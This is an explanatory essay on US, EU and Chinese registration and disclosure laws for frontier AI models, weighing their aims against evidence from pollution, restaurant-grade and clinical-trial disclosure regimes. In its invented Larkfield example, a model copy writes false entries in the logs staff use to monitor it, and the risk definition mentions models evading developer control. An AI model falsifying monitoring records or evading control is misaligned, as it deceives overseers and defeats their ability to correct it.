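# Registration and disclosure requirements for advanced AI models

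## What registration and disclosure mean

Registration and disclosure requirements legally oblige the companies that build the most capable AI systems to tell a government, the public or both that a system exists, who controls it, how they have tested it and what has gone wrong with it. China introduced such a duty in 2021, and the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have since passed their own laws. The state laws are so similar that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), called them a de facto national standard, since the large developers do business in all three states. Developers do not need permission from California or New York to train or release a model.

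### The basic terms

An advanced AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. The weights start more or less at random, and a training run then adjusts them. Computers work through an enormous body of text and other data, compare the model's predictions with the data, and change the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on smaller, more selective data and use reinforcement learning to make behaviour that scores well more likely. The result is a file, and anyone with a copy of it and enough chips can run the model. This is why governments ask who has the weights and how the developer protects them.

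Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to set a model's weights. The figure 10^26 recurs in American law. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations per second, would take almost four months to perform that many operations.

In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, so the models that qualify change every few months. New York and California instead use a fixed threshold for training compute, so a model can meet their legal definition even if it is mediocre compared with others on the market. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. California's law has the same definition, according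 to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Both states count the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer adds later.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A company qualifies on the first day of a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of their affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that a business does not become a developer merely by buying an ordinary AI application.

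In both states, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Lending it to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count. Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release, such as when engineers write software with it or researchers use it to help build its successor. Both statutes attach duties to internal use, but neither defines it.

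Much of what developers have to write about is catastrophic risk, and this also has a fixed meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
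- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not cover discriminatory outputs or job losses, however widespread. It also does not cover a fall in share prices, which New York's legislature explicitly excluded.

### Five questions

Registration and disclosure duties can be sorted by who must report, what they must report, to whom, when, and what happens if they don't. The names used in statutes can mislead, because New York's registration filing is called a "disclosure statement". Illinois uses the same phrase, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The term "model registry" can also cause confusion, because software engineers usually use it to mean a private database that tracks model versions, as the research group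 Convergence Analysis pointed out in a 2024 review of AI regulation.

| Duty | Who must tell | What | To whom | When | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer | Its identity, owners and contacts; in some schemes, a description of each model | An authority that keeps an official list | Before or soon after a covered activity begins, then at each renewal or change | A fine, usually for each day without a correct entry |
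| Notification | The developer, or the owner of a large computing cluster | That a particular event, such as a large training run, has happened or is about to | An authority | Before the event, or within a set time after it | A fine; the event itself stays lawful |
| Public disclosure | The developer | Its safety framework; a transparency report on each model | Anyone, through the developer's website | At or before release, and after important changes | A fine, which can also follow a false or misleading statement |
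| Confidential report | The developer | Incidents; assessments of risk from internal use | An authority, which does not publish the report as filed | Within hours or days of an incident, or every few months | A fine |
| Licensing | The applicant | Evidence that the activity is acceptable | An authority that decides | Before the activity, which has to wait for approval | The activity is illegal; the authority can also refuse an applicant who told it everything |

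New York's law requires registration rather than a licence, though the two are easy to confuse. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The developer only has to file correctly and pay a share of the office's costs, and no official judges the model or the company at any step in the section. A licensing authority, by contrast, can refuse an applicant who has answered every question honestly.

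The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires registration of every substance a supplier makes or imports above one tonne a year, and special authorisation for substances of high concern. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) uses REACH as one of its comparisons in proposing national registers of frontier models. Developers would file details such as model size, training compute and test results before release, but the proposal expressly excludes licensing.

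A notice covers a single event and, unlike a register entry, is not renewed. The clearest American example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required notice of "ongoing or planned" training of models above 10^26 operations. The order also called for information on who owned and possessed the model weights, and for the results of red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). In the table's terms, the order combined a notification with a confidential report, and such mixtures are common.

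The distinction between a notice and a confidential report is not sharp. An authority learns from a notice that something is happening, and from a report what the developer knows about it. But New York's incident form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement and whether internal use was involved, so one could fairly call it a notice. It counts as a confidential report because the state exempts it from public-records law.

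Information can also be disclosed to selected groups outside government without being made public. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers give details of training and deployment only to governments, but share information on risks, harms and safeguards with governments, independent experts and rival developers that contribute information of their own.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, and a developer breaking its own framework. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still provide a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the clause sets no penalty if they don't.

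### One model from plan to incident

Larkfield is an invented company with offices in San Francisco and New York and revenue of $2 billion in 2026.

In February 2027, Larkfield's board approves a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations and reserves the chips. A duty of *notification* would apply at this point. Neither California nor New York requires notification of training runs. Under the 2023 executive order, Larkfield would have had to tell the federal government about the plan, and the EU's AI Act requires notice for the largest models. If an authority *licensed* training, Larkfield would have to apply now and could not start the run until the authority approved it.

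The run starts in April. Larkfield is now a large frontier developer, so it must complete its *registration* by giving New York a statement with the company's names and addresses, three contacts and, because it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The statute doesn't require the statement to describe the model. Larkfield files through a portal that the state opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and its name goes on a public list. It must also make its first *public disclosure* by publishing a frontier AI framework on its website that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

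By August, Larkfield's own engineers are using the model to write and check code. No customer has used it, so no transparency report is due, but *confidential reporting* does apply. Larkfield sends California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it has arranged another schedule. In September, it lends the model to an outside laboratory for safety tests, which does not legally count as deployment.

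In November Larkfield starts selling access to its model. This is deployment, and it triggers a further *public disclosure*, the transparency report. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. As a large developer, Larkfield must also include summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may put all this in a system card, the long technical document that developers customarily publish with a model. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. A *licence* for releases would hold the model back until an authority approved it, but under the current rules Larkfield can start sales as soon as it publishes the report.

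At 9 a.m. on a Monday in January 2028, engineers find that a copy of the model running on Larkfield's own systems has been writing false entries in the logs that staff use to monitor it. This did not happen as part of a test. If the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, it is a critical safety incident. (The term also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and it covers loss of control or unauthorised access to the weights if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.) *Confidential reporting* applies again, this time with a deadline. New York allows 72 hours from when Larkfield determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. If Monday's discovery meets that standard, the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. California allows 15 days from discovery.

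If there had been an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Larkfield would have had 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority. According to Infobae, that warning does not replace the report to New York. Both states will publish anonymised and aggregated information on incidents once a year, so the public may never read about the false log entries specifically.

### Main steps, 2021 to 2027

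- **31 December 2021:** China issues rules on recommendation algorithms, the earliest filing duty in Convergence Analysis's review.
- **10 January 2023:** China's rules on "deep synthesis" (machine-made text, images, sound and video) take effect and extend the filing duty.
- **July 2023:** Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly propose a US national registry for large AI models.
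- **15 August 2023:** China's interim measures on generative AI take effect and bring chatbots and similar services into the filing system.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs the executive order on AI, with its reporting duties for large training runs.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes the order.
- **2 August 2025:** The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
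- **1 January 2026:** California's SB 53 takes effect; Governor Newsom had signed it on 29 September 2025, by the account in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
- **2 August 2026:** The European Commission gains the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models.
- **1 January 2027:** New York's RAISE Act takes effect, in the final version that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, the date in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
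- **1 January 2027:** Illinois's SB 315 takes effect; Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and its framework and audit duties for large developers follow on 1 January 2028.

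## What the requirements are meant to achieve

A register entry or a published safety document can prevent harm only if someone reads it and acts on it, or if the developer behaves differently because someone might. The people who propose and pass these laws have several kinds of reader in mind and hope for something different from each.

### The stated aims

McKernon and colleagues give their proposed registers four objectives. The registers would help governments monitor the capabilities and risks of leading models, enforce the law by identifying which models a rule covers and who answers for them, and write new rules for particular kinds of model. Officials would also learn the subject, because an agency that receives technical filings needs staff who can read them. Enforcement is the most ordinary of these aims. When a company registers as a corporation, it has to name an agent to accept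 legal papers, including those that start lawsuits and enforcement actions.

Kolt and colleagues also want policymakers to be better informed, but they add two goals for the industry. The first is to make developers more aware of risks. A developer that hears about a dangerous capability in a rival's model can look for it in its own. The second is to make developers' practices safer. If developers have to report the results of their safety tests, outsiders can check their claims, and a company has less to gain by rushing.

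The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) opens with ten findings that give the legislature's reasons for the law. The legislature found that information about frontier AI would increase public trust, that transparency can advance accountability and competition, and that the state needs prompt incident reports to monitor threats as new capabilities emerge. It didn't leave publication to the companies because it found that, although the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. The findings end with the statement that collective safety depends "in part" on developers taking due care, and they don't claim that disclosure alone will prevent a catastrophe.

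In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) added a democratic argument for registration. Companies were deciding how fast to release a technology that could disrupt whole economies, and only people inside those companies had full information about it. They thought this was illegitimate, however careful the executives were. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) presented registration as part of what a state needs to make and apply future rules, whatever they turn out to be. An AI Frontiers article on a workshop in August 2026 extends the idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Registering them would let authorities trace the harm an agent causes to a responsible party.

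These proposals are less independent of one another than they look. Hadfield also co-wrote the McKernon and Kolt papers, and she co-hosted the workshop.

### Two routes from information to safety

One way the requirements can work is by giving a regulator information it can act on. If a developer reports that its new model is unexpectedly good at biology, Kolt and colleagues imagine national security experts in government reading the report and proposing further tests or other measures. This needs only one competent reader with the authority to act, and the report can stay secret.

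Disclosure can also help others hold developers to account. A customer may switch to another supplier, and an investor may ask awkward questions. A researcher may notice that a safety test was too easy, or an employee may see that the published account doesn't match what happens at work. New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations of its rules, but it doesn't change their existing legal rights, so an injured person who sues on other grounds could still use a developer's published promises as evidence.

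Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who ran a research project on transparency policy at Harvard, give the fullest account of this public route. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) examined eight American disclosure systems and described an "action cycle". One of its examples is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display since 1997. The table shows this grade alongside an imagined case involving a frontier model.

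| Step | Restaurant grades | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| A government creates a duty to disclose | The county requires a grade in the window | A state requires a transparency report |
| New information appears | An A, B or C, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist | A summary of the developer's risk assessments |
| Users notice it and work out what it means for them | A diner sees a C on the door | A bank's purchasing team reads the report |
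| Users act | The diner eats elsewhere | The bank chooses a rival's model |
| The discloser notices and interprets this | The owner sees takings fall and guesses why | The developer loses the contract and asks why |
| The discloser responds | The owner cleans the kitchen | The developer strengthens its safeguards |

The cycle can break at any step. Even when it doesn't, the result may not be what the legislature wanted, because a disclosure law lets the people involved decide how to respond. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish a system that has effects from one that is effective. If shoppers use nutrition labels to choose cookies low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease. Similarly, customers might avoid a developer that reports a dangerous capability and choose one that barely looked for it.

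According to Fung and colleagues, people use new information when it helps them get something they already want, reaches them when and where they make the choice, and makes sense to them. The restaurant grade meets all three conditions, because diners want to avoid getting ill and see a single letter at the door before they decide to eat there. A model's transparency report is much harder to use, though a large customer can hire someone to read it. The more serious problem is that a company buying a model to write software benefits from its abilities but bears almost none of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to help build a weapon. Pressure on developers to reduce catastrophic risk is therefore more likely to come from researchers, journalists, staff and investors worried about lawsuits than from ordinary buyers.

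Developers may also respond to a disclosure requirement before anyone reads what they disclose. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures on their emissions, and that food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. Managers were trying to predict the reaction and act before it came. A board about to approve a release after weak testing might also act early if it knows that the company must publish a summary of the tests on its website.

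### The argument in six premises

The case for registration and disclosure rests on six premises:

1. Developers know things that other people need to know.
2. A legal duty makes developers tell, and tell accurately.
3. The recipient can understand the information.
4. The recipient has the power and the will to act on it.
5. The action comes in time.
6. The cost is smaller than the benefit.

The argument has enough premises that moderate doubts about each add up. If each of the first five had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would hold only about a third of the time. At 90% each, the figure is 59%. The requirements could still do some good if a premise fails, because a developer that expects scrutiny may improve its conduct even if the eventual reader of its disclosures is slow or confused.

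**Developers know things that others need to know.** In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues wrote that policymakers' knowledge of generative AI models depended entirely on what companies chose to disclose, and that companies could only guess what their rivals were testing. They also acknowledged that it was unclear what these models could do, even to their developers. An honest developer could therefore submit an accurate disclosure that omits the most important danger. But much of the useful information concerns things a developer does know, such as whether it has started a training run, who has access to the weights, and which safety tests it ran or skipped. Developers can therefore report identities and past events more reliably than they can estimate future risk.

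Some economists doubt that a disclosure law is necessary, since customers who value safety would reward companies that volunteer safety information. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) argue in *Targeting Transparency* that firms can still disclose too little when disclosure costs them more than they gain from it. Catastrophic risk looks like a clear case of this, because most people who would benefit from the information aren't customers.

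**A legal duty makes developers disclose information, and disclose it accurately.** Kolt and colleagues point out that a company may decide not to run rigorous safety tests if it has to reveal the results. They suggest legal safe harbours, which would protect a developer from liability arising from what it reports, along with penalties for misreporting and independent auditors to help catch it. However, a safe harbour could leave people with a weaker legal claim if the reported danger later harms them.

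New York can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the company can't quietly drop a test that it promised to run. It can still weaken the promise by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Omissions are harder to catch. In their study of laws on reporting medical errors, Fung and colleagues found that accurate disclosure was extremely hard to enforce, partly because few people are usually present when an error happens and even they may not notice it. An incident inside an AI company could be just as hard for outsiders to detect. Some developers may also never file at all. Hadfield and colleagues accept that most of those who comply will mean no harm, and they propose making it illegal to use an unregistered model, so that customers would ask for proof of registration. They add that evading such an easy requirement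 would itself be a reason to investigate. Authorities could act on that reason only if they found out that the model existed.

**The recipient can understand the information.** The best-known case against this premise is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider. They surveyed research on disclosures to consumers, borrowers and patients and concluded that these fail to inform people or improve their decisions, mainly because people can't use them. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) are more sympathetic to disclosure, but in the eighteen policies they studied in *Full Disclosure*, they also found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its readers. A critic in The Regulatory Review replied that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

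For frontier AI, a better reply is that many of the intended readers are officials and specialists. It is less certain that the officials will be able to understand the filings. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, though they still think regulators are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules for them. McKernon and colleagues expect that running a register will build expertise. That seems plausible, but it means the office will be least able to understand the filings in its first years.

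Weil and colleagues also warn that disclosure may be the wrong tool where no agreed measurements exist. McKernon and colleagues admitted in 2024 that tests of AI capabilities weren't yet good enough for deciding which models belonged on a register. They treated this as a reason to gather information before setting safety standards. Their position makes sense for a regulator who can ask follow-up questions, and New York requires each large developer to name a contact to receive them. But their approach does little to help the public compare two models whose developers used different tests.

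**The recipient has the power and the will to act.** Another critic in The Regulatory Review called disclosure a fig leaf for not regulating. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) similarly argue that policymakers should sometimes "bite the bullet", decide which problems need a real regulatory response and work out what would help.

New York's reporting rules are open to this criticism. The state's AI office must review developers' incident reports and consider sending them to the attorney general. It can also pass them to other agencies and recommend changes to the law, but the section on reporting gives it no power to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Members of the public may be no better able to act on what they learn. Fung and colleagues found that labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because workers had few other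 job options and little influence over conditions in their current jobs.

Supporters reply that governments already have relevant powers. Hadfield and colleagues mention export controls and the laws against biological weapons, which officials could enforce more easily if they knew who controlled which models. McKernon and colleagues list measures that governments might later build on a register, including audits, licences, limits on access to the most powerful models and compulsory off switches. They deny that the register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but the list may not reassure developers. Much therefore depends on whether legislators later act on the evidence that filings can supply.

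**The requirements depend on action coming in time.** Lawmaking is slow compared with AI development. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the state's legislature passed the original bill in June 2025 and that the amended law takes effect about a year and a half later. The office's first annual report on incidents is not due before January 2028. The most capable models change every few months. The public is also not guaranteed any warning of a release, because a developer may publish its transparency report on the day it deploys the model.

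Confidential reporting is faster because of New York's 72-hour limit. Deciding what counts as an incident is harder. The definition covers stolen weights and loss of control only when they result in death or bodily injury. Kolt and colleagues would also have developers report near misses. This seems sensible when the aim is to prevent an event that might kill thousands, since a regulator can learn from a near miss before anyone is killed.

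Expecting to disclose information can change a developer's decisions before a release, which is the best answer to the timing objection. This effect may fade, however. Weil and colleagues observe that some disclosure systems become costly and irrelevant because companies learn to game them or the rules fail to keep up with the market.

**The cost is smaller than the benefit.** Governor Hochul objected that the first version of New York's law imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments brought the law into line with California's. Supporters can also point out that the main duties spare smaller companies, and that a developer can meet some of them with a system card it would have published anyway.

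Registration and disclosure create risks as well as paperwork. McKernon and colleagues warn that a leak from a register could expose trade secrets or help less careful developers copy powerful training methods. Weil and colleagues note that incomplete or outdated disclosures can also mislead people.

Whether people think the requirements are worth their cost is likely to depend on whether they believe very large disasters are possible, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that ten developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance, or $50 million in total. If the only harm at stake were a $1 billion incident, roughly the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic in New York, the requirements would have to cut its yearly probability by five percentage points to pay for themselves, which is a lot to expect from reporting requirements. For a $100 billion incident,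 a cut of 0.05 points would be enough. People who think such an incident is possible will therefore find the requirements worth the money even if they doubt that the requirements do much.

### Where the aims conflict

A developer will probably be more candid with a regulator that keeps its reports confidential than it would be in public. Kolt and colleagues note that disclosure may cost developers intellectual property, damage their reputations and expose them to lawsuits. They would therefore reserve training details for governments and remove developers' names from some of the damaging information that goes to rivals and outside experts. Hadfield and colleagues also chose confidential filing, in deliberate contrast to the public database in the EU's draft AI Act. But customers and investors can't respond to reports they never see, and confidential filings do little to promote the public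 trust and competition that New York's legislature said it wanted.

New York's mix of public and confidential reporting is a reasonable compromise, but the public sees the documents that developers have the most freedom to polish and doesn't see the accounts of what went wrong. Publishing incidents without names may satisfy neither developers nor the public. There are so few large developers that readers may guess which company a report describes, so the company loses some of its protection and the public still can't be sure whom to blame.

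Another conflict is over how much information to require, because a more detailed register could help officials understand the risks much better but could do the same for a spy who broke into it. New York's registration statement is easy to complete and helps an official find the responsible company, but it doesn't describe what a model can do. McKernon and colleagues call their proposal minimal, yet it covers training data, architecture and security. The examples that Kolt and colleagues give go further and include the physical locations of the data centres used for training and lists of known software vulnerabilities.

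Requiring companies to disclose only a few measurements can also distort what they do. According to Weil and colleagues, hospitals that have to disclose some aspects of patient safety may neglect the others or discourage high-risk patients from coming. If a law required frontier developers to publish test results only on biological weapons, they might put less effort into testing for cyberattacks.

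A government that wants to use filings to design stricter rules gives developers a reason to file as little as possible. McKernon and colleagues list the wish to avoid further regulation among developers' incentives not to report. They would rely on fines and on customers who refuse unregistered models. These can punish a company for a missing entry but will do little to make it volunteer an embarrassing fact that the form doesn't require.

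## What older registers and disclosure laws have achieved

Governments have long required companies and researchers to disclose pollution, kitchen hygiene, medical experiments and stocks of dangerous substances. Some of these laws have run for decades, long enough to provide evidence on several of the six premises behind registration and disclosure. It is fairly easy to count who filed on time, harder to show that the law changed anyone's behavior, and harder still to show that fewer people got hurt because of it.

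### Toxic releases

The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. Factories that exceed a threshold for a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they released, and the government publishes the figures. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that the law gained a reputation as an immediate success even though it didn't order anyone to cut emissions. Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999.

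Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, asked whether the first Toxics Release Inventory figures, published in June 1989, told journalists and investors anything new. For investors, he used an event study, which predicts a company's share return on the day of the news from how its shares have usually moved with the market, then subtracts that prediction from the actual return. If the market rises by 1% and a share that normally matches it falls by 0.5%, the abnormal return is −1.5%. Companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns on average, and journalists were more likely to write about those with higher pollution figures. This suggests that the figures gave both groups new information, but it doesn't show whether factories went on to pollute less.

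Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day of publication later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This is good evidence that disclosure can change conduct without an order from a regulator, but it isn't conclusive, because investors don't punish companies at random. A company whose shares fell sharply may have had the most waste that it could cut cheaply, or may already have been in trouble with its neighbours, and might have made the same cuts anyway.

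There is also some doubt about whether the reported falls were real. Companies supplied the figures themselves and could estimate releases instead of measuring them, so a plant could lower its reported total by changing how it made the estimate. Reporting thresholds can also exaggerate a fall. If a plant has to report releases above 100 tonnes and goes from 101 tonnes to 99, the national total drops by 101 tonnes, although releases fell by only two. And a total in tonnes can fall when a plant switches to a smaller amount of something more poisonous.

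Even if every reported tonne were accurate, the TRI's effect would be hard to isolate, because nobody kept comparable records before it and other environmental rules were changing over the same years. Bui observed in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that people commonly credited disclosure with the reductions, although the research consisted mainly of event studies of share prices. Some companies probably did cut pollution because of the TRI, but how much of the 40% reduction it explains is unknown.

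### Restaurant grades

For years, the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows were the standard example of disclosure that worked. In November 1997, a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. The county passed its grading ordinance a month later, and it took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had already been visiting restaurants for many years, so the main change was that diners could now see the results.

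Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records with confidential sales-tax data and hospital admissions. Before hygiene grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A brought in about 5% more than those with a B. Jin and Leslie estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. The drop in admissions mattered most because, unlike higher inspection scores, it couldn't result from more generous inspectors.

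Jin and Leslie got the 20% by comparing changes between places and between illnesses. To use invented numbers, suppose that foodborne admissions fall by 30% in Los Angeles and by 10% in the rest of California, a difference of 20 percentage points. Other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, serve as a check because a cleaner kitchen shouldn't affect them. If they fall equally in both places, the method attributes all 20 points to the grades. This works only if foodborne illness in Los Angeles would have changed as it did in the rest of the state had there been no grades.

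Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles probably didn't reduce hospital admissions for foodborne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the original study's hospital data from five years to 1983–2009 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading rules, they found nearly identical "effects" there. The original statistical model also let foodborne and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends in Los Angeles but forced them to share one elsewhere. When they corrected this, the effect of the grades was no longer distinguishable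 from zero.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding of a decline relative to the rest of California, but reported that it was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. Restaurants in neighbouring counties may have improved too, perhaps because chains applied one standard everywhere, which would hide a real benefit from the grades. But the end of a regional outbreak would explain the same results even if the grades had no effect.

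The re-analysis doesn't prove that the grades failed to prevent illness. An earlier version by Ho and colleagues concluded that study designs that avoided false positives were too weak to detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most of the admissions. Ho and colleagues also did not challenge the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue finding looks fairly solid, although the television report gave diners a separate reason to start caring about hygiene. The scores are less reliable evidence of cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project, the Harvard group behind the "action cycle", acknowledges some evidence that inspectors became more lenient, and it cites Ho's findings of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

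Lawmakers had meanwhile relied heavily on the health result. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the original study, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Fung and colleagues also relied entirely on evidence from Los Angeles when they presented restaurant grades as a model for other disclosure laws.

### Clinical trials

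Medical researchers usually measure many outcomes in a clinical trial, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If they choose which one to emphasise after seeing the data, a useless drug can look effective. Under the usual statistical test, such a drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. With twenty independent outcomes, the chance that it appears beneficial on at least one is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Trial registration counters this by making researchers name their primary outcome in advance. It is the closest parallel to registering a training run before it starts, since in both cases someone records a plan before knowing the result.

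*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, but had registered none of the earlier ones there in advance.

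That perfect split is also the study's weakness, because anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some alternatives. Trials compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods, and nearly all the treatments had been studied before, so a shortage of promising drugs was an unlikely cause. But Kaplan and Irvin couldn't rule out that better routine care had made further improvements harder to detect. The institute had also become much more involved in running the trials. They therefore did not conclude that registration was the cause.

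Their most persuasive evidence is that 12 of the 25 trials in the later, registered group found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Under the old rules, the researchers could have presented many of those trials as successes. Registration made it harder to hide that the treatments hadn't done what the researchers hoped, and it probably didn't make the treatments themselves any worse.

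Reporting a trial's results is a separate duty from registering its plan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 requires many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. Two studies examined trials, from before and after the law, that supported the FDA's approval of drugs and medical devices in the United States. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covered drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions, and *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* covered high-risk heart devices.

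| Trials | Registered before the law | Registered after | Results posted before the law | Results posted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric and neurological drugs | 65 of 101 (64%) | 41 of 41 (100%) | 10 of 101 (10%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| High-risk heart devices | 24 of 48 (50%) | 115 of 117 (98%) | 7 of 48 (15%) | 98 of 117 (84%) |

These are large changes. In the drug study, researchers left 10 of 29 unfavourable or inconclusive trials unpublished before the law and published 7 more with a misleading interpretation. After the law there were only 6 such trials, and all were published, one of them with a misleading interpretation. But these are simple before-and-after comparisons, and they cover companies that were asking the FDA for permission to sell something, which gave them an unusually strong reason to satisfy the agency.

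Compliance is much worse across all covered trials. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) identified 4,209 trials on the registry whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%) and at any time for 2,686 (63.8%). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about three times higher for companies than for universities and similar sponsors, and about twelve times higher for the sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest. The US government had the lowest rate, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time.

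The study covers only results posted on the registry, so some of the missing results may have appeared in journals. The law still seems to have made some difference. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that were almost all not covered by the American reporting requirement, and found that 89.6% had no results on the registry. Universities report less than companies in any case, so this comparison is only suggestive.

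DeVito and colleagues blamed the lack of enforcement. The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day. They estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but found no sign that it had collected any. An FDA analyst told them that the agency wanted to achieve "voluntary compliance" without legal action.

The FDA has since become somewhat more active. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of those notices shows no fine against any of the eight recipients. After a petition from campaigners, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused their request for fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In 2026 it reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duties. Results were still missing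 for 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers (FDA, 2026).

Posted results may also be wrong. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the article and the registry in 74% of the late-stage trials it checked from leading journals. A reader with both versions can at least see that they differ.

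### Registers of dangerous substances

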